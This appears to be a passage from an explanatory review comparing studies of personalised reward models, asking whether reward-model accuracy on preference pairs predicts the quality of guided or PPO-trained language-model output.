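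These are some of their results on Reddit TL;DR, for users who weren't in the training data. The second column uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Accuracy of the decoding score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small networks for each user | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
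| Language model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures, but most of the rewards made the language model worse at ranking responses. Rezk and colleagues compared the two measures using Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for the three sizes of language model. A tau of 0.08 means that the method with the better reward accuracy also has the better decoding score in about 54% of pairs, so reward accuracy is nearly useless for choosing between methods. These estimates are rough because only eight methods had both measures.

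On PRISM, the shared model had a reward accuracy of 77.9%, while the personalised models ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. This fits with Eldagla and colleagues finding no gain from personalisation on the same dataset. The order of the methods changed again when the score included the language model. PReF had the most accurate personalised reward, but its decoding score ranked only 57% to 59% of pairs correctly. VPL's reward was 6 points less accurate, but its decoding score ranked 64% to 66% of pairs correctly, about the same as the shared model's 64.5%.

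### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Ranking two existing responses is different from writing a good one. For the third step, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of paper abstracts and their titles. Each preference pair consists of the author's own title and the title of a similar paper by someone else. The language model reads the abstract and writes a title, which the researchers compare with the real one, mainly using ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 based on the words two texts share.

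With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results were:

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Separate small networks for each user | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

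The shared model and LoRe produce equally good titles, although their reward accuracies differ by almost 20 points. With language models of all four sizes, the shared model, LoRe and the separate networks had ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 of each other. Such similar scores are suspicious when the rewards differ so much. Perhaps the reward seldom changed which token the system picked, or it changed the titles in ways that word overlap doesn't measure. If it seldom changed the token, we could learn little from the experiment about what a stronger reward term could do, though VPL's poor and very variable results show that some rewards did affect the text.

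The preference pairs are also a weak test of personal taste. A model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, and the shared model got 85% without knowing anything about the author. That skill doesn't help in decoding, where every candidate title is generated for the given abstract. This makes it less surprising that reward accuracy didn't predict quality. The tau between them was slightly negative across all the methods, from −0.11 to −0.15.

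At 7 billion parameters, retrieved examples did best, almost 3 points ahead of the best reward. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion, they did about 1.5 points worse than LoRe, presumably because very small models are bad at learning from examples. It is unclear how much of the gain at 7 billion reflects the author's style. Someone who has written several papers on one subject tends to reuse its vocabulary, so titles by another researcher in the same field might have helped nearly as much.

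Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This is reasonable advice for writing paper titles, but the evidence doesn't support applying it much more widely. The largest model they used is small by current standards, and a title is a few words long, while most users want help with longer texts. ROUGE-1 also measures only the words each output shares with a single reference. "Training Classifiers on Noisy Labels" and "Learning from Mislabelled Data" could be titles for the same paper, but would score zero because they share no words.

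### Why a method can win almost every comparison

Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones, as researchers often do. The shared reward model scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a reward model designed for scoring tokens, did so 99.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters, although its guided titles were slightly less similar to the authors' titles than the unguided ones were.

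Such win rates are nearly guaranteed, because the decoding procedure selects text that the reward model scores highly, and the same model then does the judging. Suppose a faulty reward model adds a point for every exclamation mark. Guided decoding fills the response with exclamation marks, and the reward model scores it above the plain version every time. The 100% win rate shows that the decoding worked as designed, but not that the user would like the response.

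A separate judge avoids this problem but can introduce others. GPT-4 judged PAD and Gemini judged EXACT, but neither judge was the user whose preferences the responses were meant to match.

### Evidence that accuracy does predict quality

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It takes 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society from a dataset that gives each question a rubric, a list of about five things the asker wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to follow the rubric and one to avoid it. Human annotators gave the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the second kind less than 1.5. Both kinds scored at least 4.3 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

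The best model in the main test, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 75.94% of the time in its best category. The main test withholds the user's profile and gives each model only the question and the two responses, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a personalised model. Models can still beat 50% because many people's rubrics include things that nearly everyone would like, and because the rejected responses are slightly worse in general. On questions about society, for example, the rejected responses averaged 4.30 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.97. Gemini got 98% to 99% right when the prompt included the actual rubric, so what it had lacked was information about what the user wanted.

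To test whether accuracy predicts quality, the researchers used each of six general reward models for both best-of-16 sampling and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model on the reward. Another language model scored the responses against the users' rubrics. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier sets of personalised preference pairs, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14.

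*Personalized RewardBench* calls its accuracy "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy. That is much too strong for correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 across six models. Random rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The correlations also depend heavily on one reward model, the least accurate, which came second in both tests. Without it, they would be 0.70 and 0.90. Each accuracy is quite precise because it comes from around a thousand pairs per category, but that doesn't make up for having only six models.

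With two of the six reward models, PPO made the language model's responses worse on average than before training. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so the language model could exploit errors in the reward.

### How far the two studies conflict

The measurements are close, though the conclusions sound opposed. Converted to Kendall's tau, the correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are 0.20 and 0.33. Rezk and colleagues found correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 between reward accuracy and the accuracy of the decoding score, and called that a failure. The disagreement is over how reward accuracy relates to the quality of the generated text, where Rezk and colleagues found slightly negative correlations. Both sets of estimates are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about a difference of that size.

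Rezk and colleagues used personalised rewards to choose tokens, while the six reward models in *Personalized RewardBench* scored complete responses without any information about the user. In each of its test pairs, both responses answer the same question and differ mainly in how well they meet the rubric, which the judge also uses to score the final responses. Accuracy on these pairs should therefore be a better guide to quality than accuracy on Rezk and colleagues' pairs in which one title belongs to another paper.

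Zhang and He offer some support for this explanation. They used the same kind of paper-title task as Pref-LaMP, along with four other writing tasks, and chose among up to 30 candidates for each prompt. On titles, a shared reward model had an average correlation of 0.24 with the true scores. But among candidates for the same abstract, the correlation was negative for 46% of abstracts, and the model's picks were no better than random ones. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's accuracy on other comparisons can be misleading.

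Separate reward models for each user had a higher average correlation but were less reliable. On product reviews, a quarter of users got a model that gave nearly every candidate the same score. Zhang and He fixed much of this by having the reward model predict both a score μ and a variance v for each candidate. If the true score is s, the loss is

½ log v + (s − μ)²/(2v).

During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − s)/v, where v is the predicted variance. For an error of 0.2, the gradient is 5 when v is 0.04 and 1.25 when v is 0.16, so examples that the model can't predict have less influence on μ. The log v term keeps the model from predicting a large variance for every example. The system uses only μ to choose a response.

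Averaged over the five tasks, the effective value of ρ was about 0.2 for both the shared model and the ordinary personal models. Adding the variance raised it to 0.61. For 30 normally distributed candidates, this increase raises the expected gain from about 0.4σ to 1.25σ. The new reward models closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random pick and the best candidate, depending on the task.

The language model in these experiments already had retrieved examples of the user's writing in its prompt, so a personal reward can add to the method that Rezk and colleagues recommend. But training the reward takes a lot of data. Zhang and He tested only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset, and trained each reward model on scores for how closely candidate responses matched what that user had written. A new user with ten comparisons would have far less data.
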